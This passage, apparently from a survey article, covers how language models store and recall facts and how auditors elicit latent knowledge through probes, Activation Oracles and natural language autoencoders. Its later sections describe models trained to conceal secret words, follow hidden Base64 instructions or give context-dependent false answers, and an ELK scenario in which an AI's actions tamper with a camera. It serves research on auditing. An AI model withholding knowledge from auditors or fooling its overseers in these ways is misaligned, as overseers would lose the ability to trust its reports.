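Mixing questions into the training data also worked, but the model learned differently. It first learned the details of the people it was asked about, mainly from the questions. It then memorised their biographies, and only later became able to answer questions about everyone else. Allen-Zhu and Li compare this to studying to pass a test. The method required eight question entries for every two biographies, a far higher proportion of questions than ordinary training data contain.

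### What retrieves a stored fact

To find out where each model held each detail, Allen-Zhu and Li froze the model, fed it biographies, and trained nearly linear probes on its last layer at six points in the text, one just before each detail. In the model trained on one biography per person, a probe for the employer was about 2% accurate at the earlier points and close to 100% at the token just before the employer's name. In the model trained on five varied biographies per person, probes could read all six details almost perfectly at the first point, when the model had seen little more than the person's name.

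So both models stored the employer in their weights, but they needed different cues to retrieve it. The first model needed the preceding sentences, as if it had learned that the person born on a certain day who studied at a certain university works for Meta. A question that gives only the name leaves out most of those cues. When Allen-Zhu and Li trained probes on the name alone, the probes' accuracy closely matched the model's on questions about held-out people. Letting the probes adjust the model's attention slightly didn't help much.

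A fact doesn't need varied wording to be recalled if similar facts have it. Allen-Zhu and Li added 100,000 "celebrities" with five varied biographies each, and fine-tuned the model only on questions about these celebrities. Accuracy on questions about the original people rose from 4.4% to 86.8%, although their biographies were the same as before. Adding ordinary encyclopedia and book text instead didn't give this benefit.

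Later studies have confirmed that variety matters. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) reuses the biographies and treats varied text as a condition for real knowledge rather than memorisation. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) tested Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion weights on questions that required applying a fact, combining it with others, or reasoning from a changed version of it. Models trained on repeated copies of the same statement did worse than those trained on restatements, question–answer pairs and implications. The models trained on repetition still often gave approximately right answers, so they had retained some information from the repeated text.

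In the same study, models trained on 24 varied prompts for recalling and paraphrasing a fact became better at using it in other ways, even though none of the prompts showed such use. This suggests that training need not pose each kind of question. Transfer between languages seems harder, as models often can't recall in one language what they learned in another. *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026) studies why, using 200–300 short documents per language about each invented entity.

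### Questions before documents

If models store facts in the form that training rewards, then training them on questions should change how they store documents they are trained on afterwards. *Instruction-tuned Language Models are Better Knowledge Learners* (Jiang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) tested this with Llama-2 and the opening sections of Wikipedia articles on the year 2023. The models were trained on 1,720 film articles and their questions, then tested on questions about another 256 film articles.

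Before any of this training, the version with 7 billion weights answered 9.5% of the test questions correctly, or 72.2% when given the article. Training on the test articles until the model could predict nearly every word raised its score without the article to only 27.6%. The table compares ways of adding the practice material.

| Training, in order | Correct |
|---|---|
| Test articles only | 27.6% |
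| Practice articles, then test articles | 26.9% |
| Test articles, then practice questions | 27.1% |
| Practice questions, then test articles | 28.6% |
| All articles, then practice questions | 30.3% |
| All articles, then practice questions mixed with test articles | 30.2% |
| Everything mixed together | 39.4% |
| Practice questions and articles together, then test articles | 45.4% |
| Practice questions, then both together, then test articles | 48.1% |

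The usual order, with questions last, gives 30.3%. Repeating the test articles during the question stage didn't help, so forgetting doesn't explain why this is so low. Extra practice on articles had no effect without questions, so it doesn't explain the benefit of the best methods. Jiang and colleagues also tried giving more weight to the words in the test articles that would turn out to be answers. That didn't help either, so the questions do more than indicate which words matter.

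The cleanest test of order changed only the arrangement of the practice material. The model saw each practice question and its article three times. It scored 38.2% when all three repetitions of the question came before those of the article. With the article first, it scored 27.2%, no better than without the practice. When the model instead cycled through all the material three times, the scores were closer, at 45.9% with questions first and 43.2% with articles first. Order mattered less here because most encounters with a question came after one reading of its article and before another.

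Seeing practice questions alone before the test articles raised the score of the larger Llama-2, which has 70 billion weights, from 41.7% to 49.7%, and the smaller model's by one point. Practice on other subjects also helped. When the practice material came from areas such as economics and politics, the smaller model answered 36.9% of the film questions, compared with 23.6% when the questions came last. After the same practice, it learned the biographies of Allen-Zhu and Li's invented people and answered 58.1% of questions about them, compared with 29.6% without practice.

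The questions a model expects can therefore affect how it stores facts it meets later. But the practice and test questions were all short factual questions about an article, and even the best method scored 24 points lower than answering with the article available.

### The reversal curse

Reversing a question is a harder test. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, fine-tuned GPT-3 on invented facts such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". Each fact appeared in 30 wordings, always in the same direction. The table shows how often the largest model then answered correctly.

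| Order in training | Question in the same order | Question in reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

When the model had seen a description only after the name, prompting it with the description made the right name no more likely than a random one. Training on paraphrases didn't help because they all kept the name first, and neither did including other facts in both orders. GPT-4 showed a similar gap on real people. It could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but could name the celebrity from the parent only 33% of the time. Models can answer in either direction when the original sentence is in the prompt.

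Models may fail at reversed questions because training on a sentence that runs from A to B rewards predicting B after A, but never A after B. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) analyzes a simplified transformer in which one block of the weight matrix stores forward associations and another stores reverse ones. It proves that training on forward sentences alone leaves the reverse block at zero, so the right answer to a reversed question scores no higher than the wrong ones.

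In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) tested which predictions a model must be trained to make. They trained models to fill in hidden words in statements linking A to B, so the models sometimes had to recover A from B. BERT then correctly answered 86.4% of reversed questions about invented celebrities, which gave B and asked for A. Gemma-3 4B answered 45.0% correctly after a version of this training adapted to left-to-right models. When the researchers never hid A, both scores fell to zero.

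Coda-Forno and colleagues conclude that even the successful models probably stored a fact and its reverse as two separate entries. The models' internal states for the two were far apart, and linear probes could not reliably distinguish such pairs from pairs of different facts. A nonlinear connection between the two entries remains possible.

Other remedies supply the missing predictions. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, trained models on text in both normal and reversed order, with names kept intact, and greatly improved their answers to reversed questions. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) studies models that fill in hidden words in any order. It also notes that swapping the two halves of a sentence doesn't always produce a fair question. For example, "Tom Cruise is an actor"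 gives no reason to answer "Tom Cruise" when someone asks for an actor.

### Reciting a rule without being able to apply it

In *Latent learning*, Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues (2025) treat the reversal curse as one case of a broader failure. They trained transformers on many codebooks, each translating 40 symbols into code. Some training documents defined a codebook, and others used it to encode a message. For certain codebooks, some symbols appeared in the definition but never in a message.

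The trained model could recite these definitions from memory. It could also encode messages that contained the unused symbols when the prompt included their definitions, but it scored close to zero when the prompt left them out. Training had rewarded it for completing the definitions and for encoding other symbols, but never for encoding these symbols from memory.

Putting the relevant training document back into the prompt largely solved the problem, but only for models whose training also included documents that show how to use information in a prompt. Models trained without such documents were only about 6% accurate on the unused symbols.

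But ordinary models handled reversed questions fairly well on a set of more natural sentences, where similar things shared many properties. Lampinen and colleagues attribute this to association. For example, a model can guess that an eagle has wings from what it has learned about birds. Performance fell when they removed most of these clues.

### Reversed questions in newer models

The gap between directions has become much smaller in large models. Calderon and colleagues counted a fact as stored if a model could supply it in its original passage. For stored facts, GPT-5 correctly answered 82.9% of questions in the original direction and 74% of reversed ones without reasoning first. With reasoning, the gap fell from 9 points to 2. Changing only the wording of a question had no detectable effect in any of the 13 models, perhaps because most facts on Wikipedia also appear elsewhere in other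 words.

In multiple-choice tests, reversed questions were no harder than direct ones. Calderon and colleagues take this as evidence that the models have learned the association in both directions and merely fail to recall it. But the options include the right name, so the model can check each candidate in the forward direction. A model that has only learned where Oasis played its first gig can pick Oasis from a list of bands when given the venue. Reasoning could help similarly, if the model generates candidates and checks them. Neither result requires a stored link from the venue to the band.

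Rarity now matters more than direction. Gemini-3-Pro had stored 99.5% of the facts from the most-visited fifth of Wikipedia pages and 94.5% of those from the least-visited fifth. It could recall 84.6% of the stored facts from the popular pages but only 63.3% of those from the obscure ones. The gap in recall is what we would expect from the experiments with invented biographies if well-known facts appear in more varied forms. But page visits measure popularity rather than variety, so the comparison can't confirm that explanation.

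Models designed for reasoning also used it to recover 40–65% of the stored facts they could not recall directly, compared with 5–20% of the facts they had apparently not stored. A failure to answer immediately is therefore weak evidence that a fact is absent from the weights.

### Which features are worth the space

Some facts are missing from the weights altogether, because the weights have limited room. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) studied what a network keeps when it has more features to represent than numbers to hold them. The networks compress the features and then try to reconstruct them. Each feature has a probability of being present and an importance, which sets how much an error in reconstructing it counts.

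The smallest case has two features, x₁ and x₂, and one number to store them in. Each feature is present with probability p, independently of the other. It takes a random value between 0 and 1 when present and is 0 otherwise. Errors in the first feature have importance 1, and errors in the second have a smaller importance I. The network can either store only x₁ and always output the average for x₂, or store the difference x₁ − x₂ and read a positive number as the first feature and a negative one as the second. The second option is superposition, in which features share the same space. It works perfectly unless both features are present, in which case each reconstruction is off by the smaller of the two values.

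Working out the average squared error, weighted by importance, gives

store only x₁: I · (p/3 − p²/4)

store both: (1 + I) · p²/6.

Suppose the second feature is a tenth as important as the first, so I = 0.1. If each feature is present half the time, the loss is 0.010 when the network stores only the first and 0.046 when it stores both, so it should drop the second. If each is present 5% of the time, the losses are 0.0016 and 0.0005, so it should keep both. The two losses are equal when each feature is present with probability p = 4I/(2 + 5I), which is 0.16 here. If the features were equally important, storing both would give the lower loss up to p = 0.57.

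Rarity helps only by making collisions rare. If the second feature becomes rarer while the first stays present half the time, the benefit of storing the second and the harm from collisions shrink together. With I = 0.1, the network should still drop the second feature.

Elhage and colleagues found the same pattern when they trained networks to store five features of varying importance in two numbers. When all the features were usually present, the network kept the two most important ones. It kept four when each feature was absent 80% of the time, and all five when each was absent 90% of the time. They caution that it is unclear how much of this applies to real networks.

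### How many bits fit

A later part of the biography series in *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2024) measures how many facts a model's weights can hold. The facts are random, so the researchers can calculate the fewest bits a model must have stored to reach its accuracy. Models trained on each fact 1,000 times stored about 2 bits per weight, and those trained on each fact 100 times stored about 1 bit. At 2 bits per weight, a model with 7 billion weights could hold 14 billion bits, which Allen-Zhu and Li estimate is more than all the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English textbooks.

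Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained models on random strings instead of facts. They calculated how much the trained model shortened the description of each string, and added up the reductions. As they trained on more strings, the total levelled off at about 3.6 bits per weight. Storing each weight in 32 bits instead of 16 raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83, so most of the extra bits stored no additional data.

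These constants depend on the set-up. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) gives a range of 2–4 bits per weight from this work, but *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) measured only about 0.8 in another family of transformers that had to memorise random labels. At 3.6 bits per weight, the earlier limit for the smallest OLMo2 model falls from 0.004 bits per training token to about 0.0009.

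A shortage of space can't explain the failure with the single biographies, though. The five independent details about each person take about 47 bits, or 4.7 million bits for 100,000 people. The smallest model had 124 million weights, which at 2 bits per weight could hold about 50 times as much.

A model does run short of space for useful facts when it also trains on a lot of other text. Allen-Zhu and Li mixed useful facts with seven times as many tokens of "junk" and showed the model each useful fact 100 times. It stored only a twentieth as much useful knowledge as it did without the junk. Putting a special token at the start of every useful passage, much as a web address might identify a reliable site, gave the model a way to tell these passages from the junk and reduced the loss from a factor of 20 to a factor of 2. Showing the useful facts more often also helped.

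Larger models store more facts, but don't necessarily recall a larger share of them. In the Gemma3 family, Calderon and colleagues found that the proportion of facts the model had not stored fell from 85% at 1 billion weights to 23% at 27 billion. The proportion it had stored but couldn't recall without reasoning rose to a peak of 40%. Part of that rise is unavoidable, because a model that stores more facts has more that it can fail to recall.

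## Eliciting facts from models that were not trained on auditors' questions

A stored fact that a model can't recall is a nuisance to users and a larger problem for auditors, who inspect the model and ask questions that it was never rewarded for answering in training. An auditor might ask whether a medical model used a patient's postcode or detected two conflicting entries in the patient's record. Developers can add such questions to the training data only if someone can check the answers, which is often not possible.

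### The vault and the reporter

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates the problem with a diamond kept in a vault. An AI system controls the vault's sensors and machinery. Its predictor takes a proposed series of actions and predicts what the vault's camera will show. People judge the predicted video, and the system carries out actions whose video looks good. Some complicated series of actions might tamper with the camera so that it still shows the diamond after a thief has taken it. A predictor that gets this video right must have taken the tampering into account somewhere in its computation, but it outputs only the video.

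The obvious remedy is to add a second output, the reporter, which uses the predictor's internal states to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there. People train the reporter on simple cases where they are sure of the answer, and hope it will also be right in cases they can't follow.

Two kinds of reporter would do well in this training. A "direct translator" converts what the predictor has computed into human terms. A "human simulator" predicts what a person would believe after watching the video. In the simple cases people are right, so both reporters give the same answers. They differ only when the video would fool a person, which is when the auditor most needs the reporter. Mistakes in the labels make training favour the simulator. If people mislabel 50 of 10,000 training cases, a perfect human simulator matches all 10,000 labels, while a perfect direct translator matches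 9,950.

One proposed fix rewards reporters whose answers depend more sensitively on the predictor's state, since a human simulator needs only the video. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* gives a counterexample in which the reporter uses the predictor's state as a source of random numbers to pick one of the situations a person would consider consistent with the video. Its answers would then vary with the state without revealing what the state represents.

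### What feedback can't distinguish

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) restates the problem with causal influence diagrams. These are graphs with nodes for facts about the world, an agent's decisions and its rewards, and arrows that show what influences what. In one example, an agent reads a weather report with three measurements and answers questions about the weather. Sunshine affects the measurements, but the developers have no record of it, and the reward can depend only on what they observe. The diagram therefore has no arrow from sunshine to the reward.

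The diagrams allow a precise distinction between truth and honesty. An answer is truthful if it matches the facts. It is honest if it gives the value y that is most probable in the agent's own model A of the world, given its observations o:

Pr_A(Y = y | o) ≥ Pr_A(Y = y′ | o) for every other value y′.

Suppose an agent's model assigns a 70% probability to a day having been sunny, but the day was cloudy. The answer "sunny" is then honest but not truthful. Friedl and colleagues prove that, in suitable environments, a sufficiently capable agent's honest answers are exactly its truthful ones. Rewarding true answers therefore looks like a promising way to train for honesty.

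Their other theorems show how this can fail. Suppose an engineer labels pieces of computer code as correct or faulty, and a model learns to predict the labels. If the engineer's mistakes follow a learnable pattern, every optimal model will reproduce them. Such a model is an "evaluation simulator", which gives the answer the evaluator would believe. If the engineer makes no mistakes during training but would miss a subtler bug later, honest models and evaluation simulators get the same reward. A training method that selects models only by performance may then produce either.

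This impossibility result doesn't establish how likely the bad outcome is. It also doesn't cover methods that favour honest models for some other reason, for example because they use the models' internal states. Friedl and colleagues assume that the agent and its developers divide the world into the same variables, and that the agent makes the best possible use of its model. An agent in this framework therefore has a best guess about every variable. The framework can't represent a conclusion that a model could have drawn from its input but never did.

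### Three causes of a failed audit

Suppose a language model summarises a contract in which clauses 4 and 19 contradict each other. The summary doesn't mention this, and when an auditor asks whether the model detected a contradiction, it answers "no". There are three possible causes:

- The model never compared the clauses, so it never computed the fact.
- The model compared them and its states record the conflict, but nothing connects this record to an answer.
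- The model could report the conflict, but training has taught it to withhold the fact.

The same division applies to facts in the weights, where the first cause is that the model never stored the fact. The table lists the results an auditor should expect from three tests.

| Test | Never computed | Not connected | Withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does a reader do better with the model's states than with the text alone? | No | Yes | Yes |
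| Does the fact affect other things the model does? | No | Sometimes | Usually |
| Can a new prompt bring out the fact after the source text is gone? | No | Rarely | Often |

A "reader" here is anything that extracts answers from a model's internal states, such as a linear probe or a second language model. A "no" in the first row is more convincing when the reader is more powerful. For the second row, the auditor has to intervene, for example by removing the fact from the states and checking whether the summary changes. The third test works only without the source text, because a model that can still read the contract may compare the clauses for the first time when the question arrives.

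### Right answers that a model never gives

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, measured how much factual knowledge language models hold without expressing it. They define knowledge by ranking. For each question, they pair every correct answer with every plausible wrong one, score all the answers by some method, and calculate

K = pairs in which the correct answer scores higher / all pairs.

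A model has hidden knowledge if a method that uses its internal states gives a higher average K than any method that uses only its output probabilities.

One of the questions Gekhman and colleagues asked Gemma 2 9B was which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus. B58 is also the name of a BMW engine. They compared each of two correct answers, "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses", with each of four wrong ones, and measured K, the fraction of these eight pairs in which the correct answer scored higher. When they scored answers by how likely the model was to produce them, "BMW" came first with a probability of 76%, and K was 3/8. When they asked the model whether each answer was true, K was 5/8. A linear probe on the model's internal states ranked all eight pairs correctly.

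They repeated this for about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors, using three models with 7 to 9 billion weights. For each question, they sampled 1,000 answers and added the correct one if it was missing. The probe's K was on average 40% higher, in relative terms, than the best output-based method's. The gap was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. On 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts.

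Nobody had trained these models to conceal facts such as which company makes a bus, so withholding is an unlikely explanation. The facts seem to be present but poorly connected to the process that generates answers. The probe is of limited help to an auditor because it can only score proposed answers. Choosing the answer it scored highest among the 1,000 samples raised accuracy from 21.2% to 23.7%. When the candidates also included the correct answer, accuracy rose to 32.0%.

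### Models that answer differently for Alice and Bob

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) built models that give false answers in some contexts. They fine-tuned eight language models on each of 12 sets of true-or-false questions, which made 96 models. Training rewarded the correct answer when the prompt contained the name Alice, and a particular kind of mistake when it contained Bob. In the addition questions, for example, Bob's rule adds one to the first digit of the sum, so the model should call 23 + 45 = 78 true for Bob and false for Alice.

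Mallen and colleagues then trained probes on Alice's questions and tested them on Bob's. They scored each probe by AUROC, the chance that it rates a random true statement above a random false one. To show how much of the truth a probe recovered, they used

gap recovered = (probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

The ceiling is the AUROC of a probe trained on correct labels in Alice's contexts, and the floor is the AUROC of a probe trained on Bob's labels in his contexts. The best method compared the model's states after "true" and after "false" as the answer to the same question, and it recovered 89% of the gap between floor and ceiling. When the probe was trained only on Alice's easiest questions and tested on Bob's hardest, it still recovered 75%. The average floor in this harder test was 0.53 and the ceiling 0.87, so the probe's AUROC was about 0.79.

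The method depends on the auditor having some trustworthy answers. Two methods that search for a truth-like pattern without labels recovered only 15% and 36% of the gap on Bob's hard questions when trained on Alice's and Bob's examples together. Mallen and colleagues also tried a detector that learned the normal pattern of states from Alice's easy questions and flagged departures from it. It distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an AUROC of 0.95, but the auditor can't learn the right answer from a flag.

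The probes succeeded partly because training had taught the models to compute the correct answers for Alice. In the addition questions, the model reads the sum before the name that indicates which answer training will reward, so training favors computing the correct answer whichever name follows. When Mallen and colleagues trained a probe on correct labels in Bob's own contexts, it recovered 98.4% of the gap, so the states were missing almost nothing. The experiment is a good test of whether a probe can find the correct answer when the model gives a false one, but a poor test of what happens when the model has never computed the correct answer.

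### Secret words and hidden instructions

In later testbeds, researchers train models to use a fact and deny having it. In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned 20 copies of Gemma 2 9B to play the party game Taboo. Each copy was trained to give hints about a different secret word without saying it. The word didn't appear in the training conversations, so each model had to infer it from the hints.

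The table compares ways of finding the word. The logit lens applies the model's output layer to a state from an earlier layer, which produces a list of likely tokens. A sparse autoencoder breaks a state into a few features from a learned dictionary.

| Method | Models whose word it found in ten attempts | Successful attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Asking directly | 0% | 0% |
| Prompts designed to trick the model | 17.5% | 2.4% |
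| Starting the model's reply with "My secret word is", before the game | 15% | 2% |
| The same, after three turns of the game | 70% | 57.5% |
| Another model guessing from the hints | 95% | 54.5% |
| Logit lens, one guess | 35% | 16.5% |
| Logit lens, five guesses | 75% | 35% |
| Sparse autoencoder, one guess | 35% | 12% |
| Sparse autoencoder, five guesses | 55% | 35% |

Two methods that need no access to the model's internals had the highest success rates. The model has to use the word to give good hints, so readers can often guess the word from the hints.

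Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, added two subtler secrets. One kind of model receives a second instruction in Base64, an encoding that turns text into random-looking characters, and must follow the instruction without revealing it. Another gives advice suited to a user of one gender but denies having any information about the user's gender. Writing the start of the model's reply, or having the model write the user's next message, worked best in two of the three settings, and methods that read the model's internal states worked best in the third. If a fact comes out this easily when the opening words change, it was available for an answer all along, which suggests that the model was withholding it.

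Each of these models learned to use its secret. The Taboo model needs the word for its hints, the second model must decode the instruction to obey it, and the third needs the user's gender to choose its advice. Cywiński and colleagues confirmed this with tasks that each kind of model could do well only by using its secret. They justify searching the models' internal states by arguing that a model must represent a secret to act on it. That argument doesn't cover a contradiction in a contract if the model had no reason to look for it.

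*Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) studies censored Chinese models instead of planting a secret in a model, which makes the concealment more realistic. Its methods include writing the start of the model's reply, fine-tuning for honesty and steering internal states. But the paper still studies knowledge that a model withholds. A test for facts the model never computed would need inputs that imply a conclusion the model hasn't drawn, and a method for reading the model would pass by reporting that the conclusion is absent.

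### Training one model to read another

A probe answers only the question it was trained on. Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024), in *LatentQA*, trained a language model to answer any question about another model's states. This reader, which they call a decoder, starts as a copy of the other model, the target. They insert the target's layer 15 states into the reader's first layer and add a question in ordinary language.

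To make training examples, Pan and colleagues put an instruction such as "Be a pirate" before a user's message, and had OpenAI's o1 write questions and answers about how the target would behave. They often gave the reader only the states at the user's message, so that it couldn't copy the instruction from the states at the instruction itself. After training on the resulting 16,732 examples, the reader beat linear probes by 32.2 percentage points at extracting facts such as an athlete's sport. It also beat GPT-4 by 10.8 points at identifying hidden instructions, although GPT-4 saw the user's message and the target's reply.

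Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained similar readers on a wider range of tasks. They added yes/no questions about texts and a task in which the reader predicts the words just before or after the states it receives. In total, they used about a million examples. They insert a state v by adding it to the reader's own state h at a placeholder token, rescaled to the same length:

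h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖.

Although these readers were not trained on secret-keeping models, they found the Taboo word in 21% of cases, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that reads internal states. The logit lens had done better than 4% in the first Taboo experiment, but here the prompts asked for the secret directly. For the encoded instructions, the Activation Oracle scored 59% and the best earlier internal method scored 52%. Adding more kinds of training task usually improved results, so a wider range of questions helps a reader much as it helps the models it reads.

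In another test, Karvonen and colleagues fine-tuned models on biographies of 100 invented people, assigning attributes such as a favourite food so that a name gave no clue to them. They then gave the reader only the states for "My name is" followed by a name. Readers for the open models named the right attribute about 14% of the time, compared with 5% for an untrained reader, and the reader for Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35%. The readers came from copies of the original models, which had never seen the biographies, so they couldn't have answered from their own weights. The fine-tuned models themselves had also learned the facts narrowly, answering over 80% of open questions about the people but doing little better than chance on yes/no versions.

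An audit can also fail because of the reader. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, found that a reader asked whether a model was flattering the user was right only 50% of the time, because it nearly always answered "no". The difference between its scores for "yes" and "no" still separated the cases well, with an AUROC of 0.83. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) reports that a reader built from a model trained to conceal a word was very poor at finding that word, so an auditor should build the reader from a copy without this training.

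The main training of the newest readers uses no questions. Anthropic (2026) introduced natural language autoencoders, which are pairs of language models. One model turns an internal state into a short English description, and the other tries to rebuild the state from that description. Reinforcement learning rewards the pair when the rebuilt state is close to the original. Anthropic used these autoencoders to audit its model Claude Opus 4.6 before release. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* reports that AI agents with access to the descriptions did better than agents without them at investigating a deliberately misaligned model.

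A description can produce a good reconstruction even if some of its claims are false. If it mentions a contract and says that the model found a contradiction, the mention of the contract may be enough to rebuild most of the state. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) therefore checks each claim separately. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) points out that training never requires a description to rule out other accounts of the same state. The descriptions may also be biased towards describing the text itself, because both models first train on summaries of the text that led to each state, as *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) explains.

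### When the reader works out the answer itself

In a post about Activation Oracles, Anthropic describes a model that has picked up several clues that a user is Irish but has not combined them to reach that conclusion. A powerful model reading its activations could find the clues and draw the conclusion itself, leading the auditor to attribute to the first model a belief it never formed. The risk is serious for language models because their states preserve enough of the prompt for a suitable method to recover it.

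In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) tested for this confound in four ways. They began with the kind of fact-extraction questions Pan and colleagues had used. A LatentQA reader with access to Llama's states answered 64% correctly, and so did a copy of Llama given only the original text and the question. These questions therefore can't show whether a reader learns anything from the states beyond the text.

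Next, they trained a separate model to reconstruct the text from the states, and gave only the reconstruction to an ordinary copy of Llama. Llama again averaged 64% across the six kinds of question. A reader could therefore have achieved its result by reconstructing the text and answering from its own knowledge, though this doesn't prove that it did.

The third control used facts that only the target had learned. Li and colleagues fine-tuned target models on three sets of invented people. In the first set, the attributes matched what the names suggested, and the LatentQA reader identified the country of origin 72% of the time. Its accuracy fell to 3% on the second set, where they had shuffled the attributes, and to zero on the third, where the names and attributes were both made up. The high score on the first set therefore came largely from guesses based on the names.

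The fourth control comes closest to testing what the reader does when the target lacks a fact. Li and colleagues taught the made-up facts to the reader but not to the target. The reader still scored between 12% and 45%, depending on the attribute, when a faithful reader should have scored zero. It averaged 27% over the six attributes, and did no better (24%) in a similar experiment where the target had learned the facts too. Guessing accounts for part of both scores, because each attribute had at most ten possible values.

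Newer readers look better in the experiment with 100 invented people. Karvonen and colleagues gave the facts only to the target, and their readers still found some of them. But *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* finds that many apparent successes come from paraphrasing nearby text, and that the readers often give vague answers or invent details when questioned further.

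Bauer and colleagues tried to remove the shortcut from the training questions. They had Claude Sonnet 4.6 split the target model's written reasoning in two and write a question about the second part. The question had to be hard to answer from the text of the first part but plausibly answerable from the target's states at that point. This change raised the reader's score on their benchmark from 0.244 to 0.310, where zero is chance, and their full set of changes raised it to 0.435. The shortcut may partly remain, because a reader that starts as a copy of the target could recover the first part and continue the reasoning as the target would.

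Some controls change the states instead of the questions. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, subtracted the original model's state from a Taboo model's. This should cancel much of what the two states share, including the content of the prompt. Descriptions of what remained revealed the secret word for most of the Taboo models. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) swaps in a state from a different text but keeps the same list of possible answers. If the ranking of the answers doesn't change with the state, it must come from the reader.

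In *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) use one model to reconstruct text from a target model's state and a second model, which they don't train, to answer questions about that text. This approach recovered up to 17.1 percentage points more of the gist and 9.3 points more of the details than the best competing method. An auditor can read the reconstructed text and see what the answer is based on. But the second model can still draw conclusions that the target never drew, so a right answer shows only that the state contained enough information to infer it.

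Measures of confidence reduce random errors but don't solve this problem. On the Taboo task, Bauer and colleagues sampled ten answers for each item and kept only the items on which at least eight agreed. Accuracy rose from 46.6% to 94.3%, but only 19.4% of the items remained. In *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp (2026) found that scoring a list of possible answers works better when the auditor can supply one, and that asking the reader to state its confidence is useless. But if a reader works out the same conclusion from the recovered text every time, its answers will all agree, whether or not the target reached that conclusion.

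### Remedies and their costs

If a model never computed a fact, the simplest remedy is to ask about it while the model can still read the source text. This requires keeping the full text, because a version shortened for one purpose often lacks the evidence needed for another. The model also has to process the text again for each new round of questions. For a fact stored in the weights, the source is a training document, which an outside auditor may not have.

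If the model finds the contradiction when given the contract again, that doesn't show whether it had found it when it wrote the summary. An auditor who needs to know that must save the internal states from the original run and compare what a reader gets from them with what it gets from the text. For a long text, those states can take up tens of gigabytes. Keeping the text also doesn't prevent withholding, because a model that has learned to deny a fact can still deny it when given the source.

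Training on a wider range of questions helps with facts that have no connection to an answer. It can also make the model compute things it would otherwise ignore, because they now affect its reward. The earlier experiments on facts in weights suggest that the benefit extends to new documents and, to some extent, new subjects. A rare topic may still get too small a share of the training to make a difference. Asking for graded choices, like the bets against lottery tickets, would elicit more information than yes/no questions do.

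The main difficulty is getting reliable answers. Developers can widen the range of questions a model expects only to those whose answers someone can check, and on other questions the model may have learned to say what the checker would believe. Training also changes the model, so correct answers afterwards don't show what the earlier version had computed. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* instead trains the target model to keep its states easy to decode, and measures how much this increases next-word prediction error relative to a comparison model. *Split Personality Training* (2026) trains a second persona inside the model to report what the first one doesn't, on the reasoning that a model may explain its own computations better than an outside reader can.

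A separate reader is best suited to facts that are withheld or unconnected, because it doesn't depend on the target's willingness or ability to answer. Training one takes fairly little computation. Karvonen and colleagues needed 10 hours on one high-end processor for a model with 8 billion weights, and 90 hours on a somewhat better one for a model with 70 billion. But the reader needs access to internal states, and Cywiński and colleagues note that outside auditors of unreleased models generally get only inputs and outputs. Each answer also takes more computation than producing the state did, whereas a linear probe takes almost none to run. For narrow questions with enough labelled examples, a probe may be the better choice, since Bauer and colleagues found that extra training on such tasks never made their reader better than simple probes. They add that in many settings, reading the model's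 written reasoning gives the same insight.

The original objection about the vault also applies to a reader. It learns from answers that a person or another model wrote, usually from the text, so it may learn to say what that writer would infer. Activation Oracles are also not trained to express uncertainty, and they often guess when the states contain little relevant information. Training on examples whose correct answer is "the model has not worked this out" might help, but developers would need to be sure that this answer was true. Li and colleagues could be sure because they controlled which facts each model had learned. It is much harder to be sure that a model reading an ordinary contract never compared two of its clauses.
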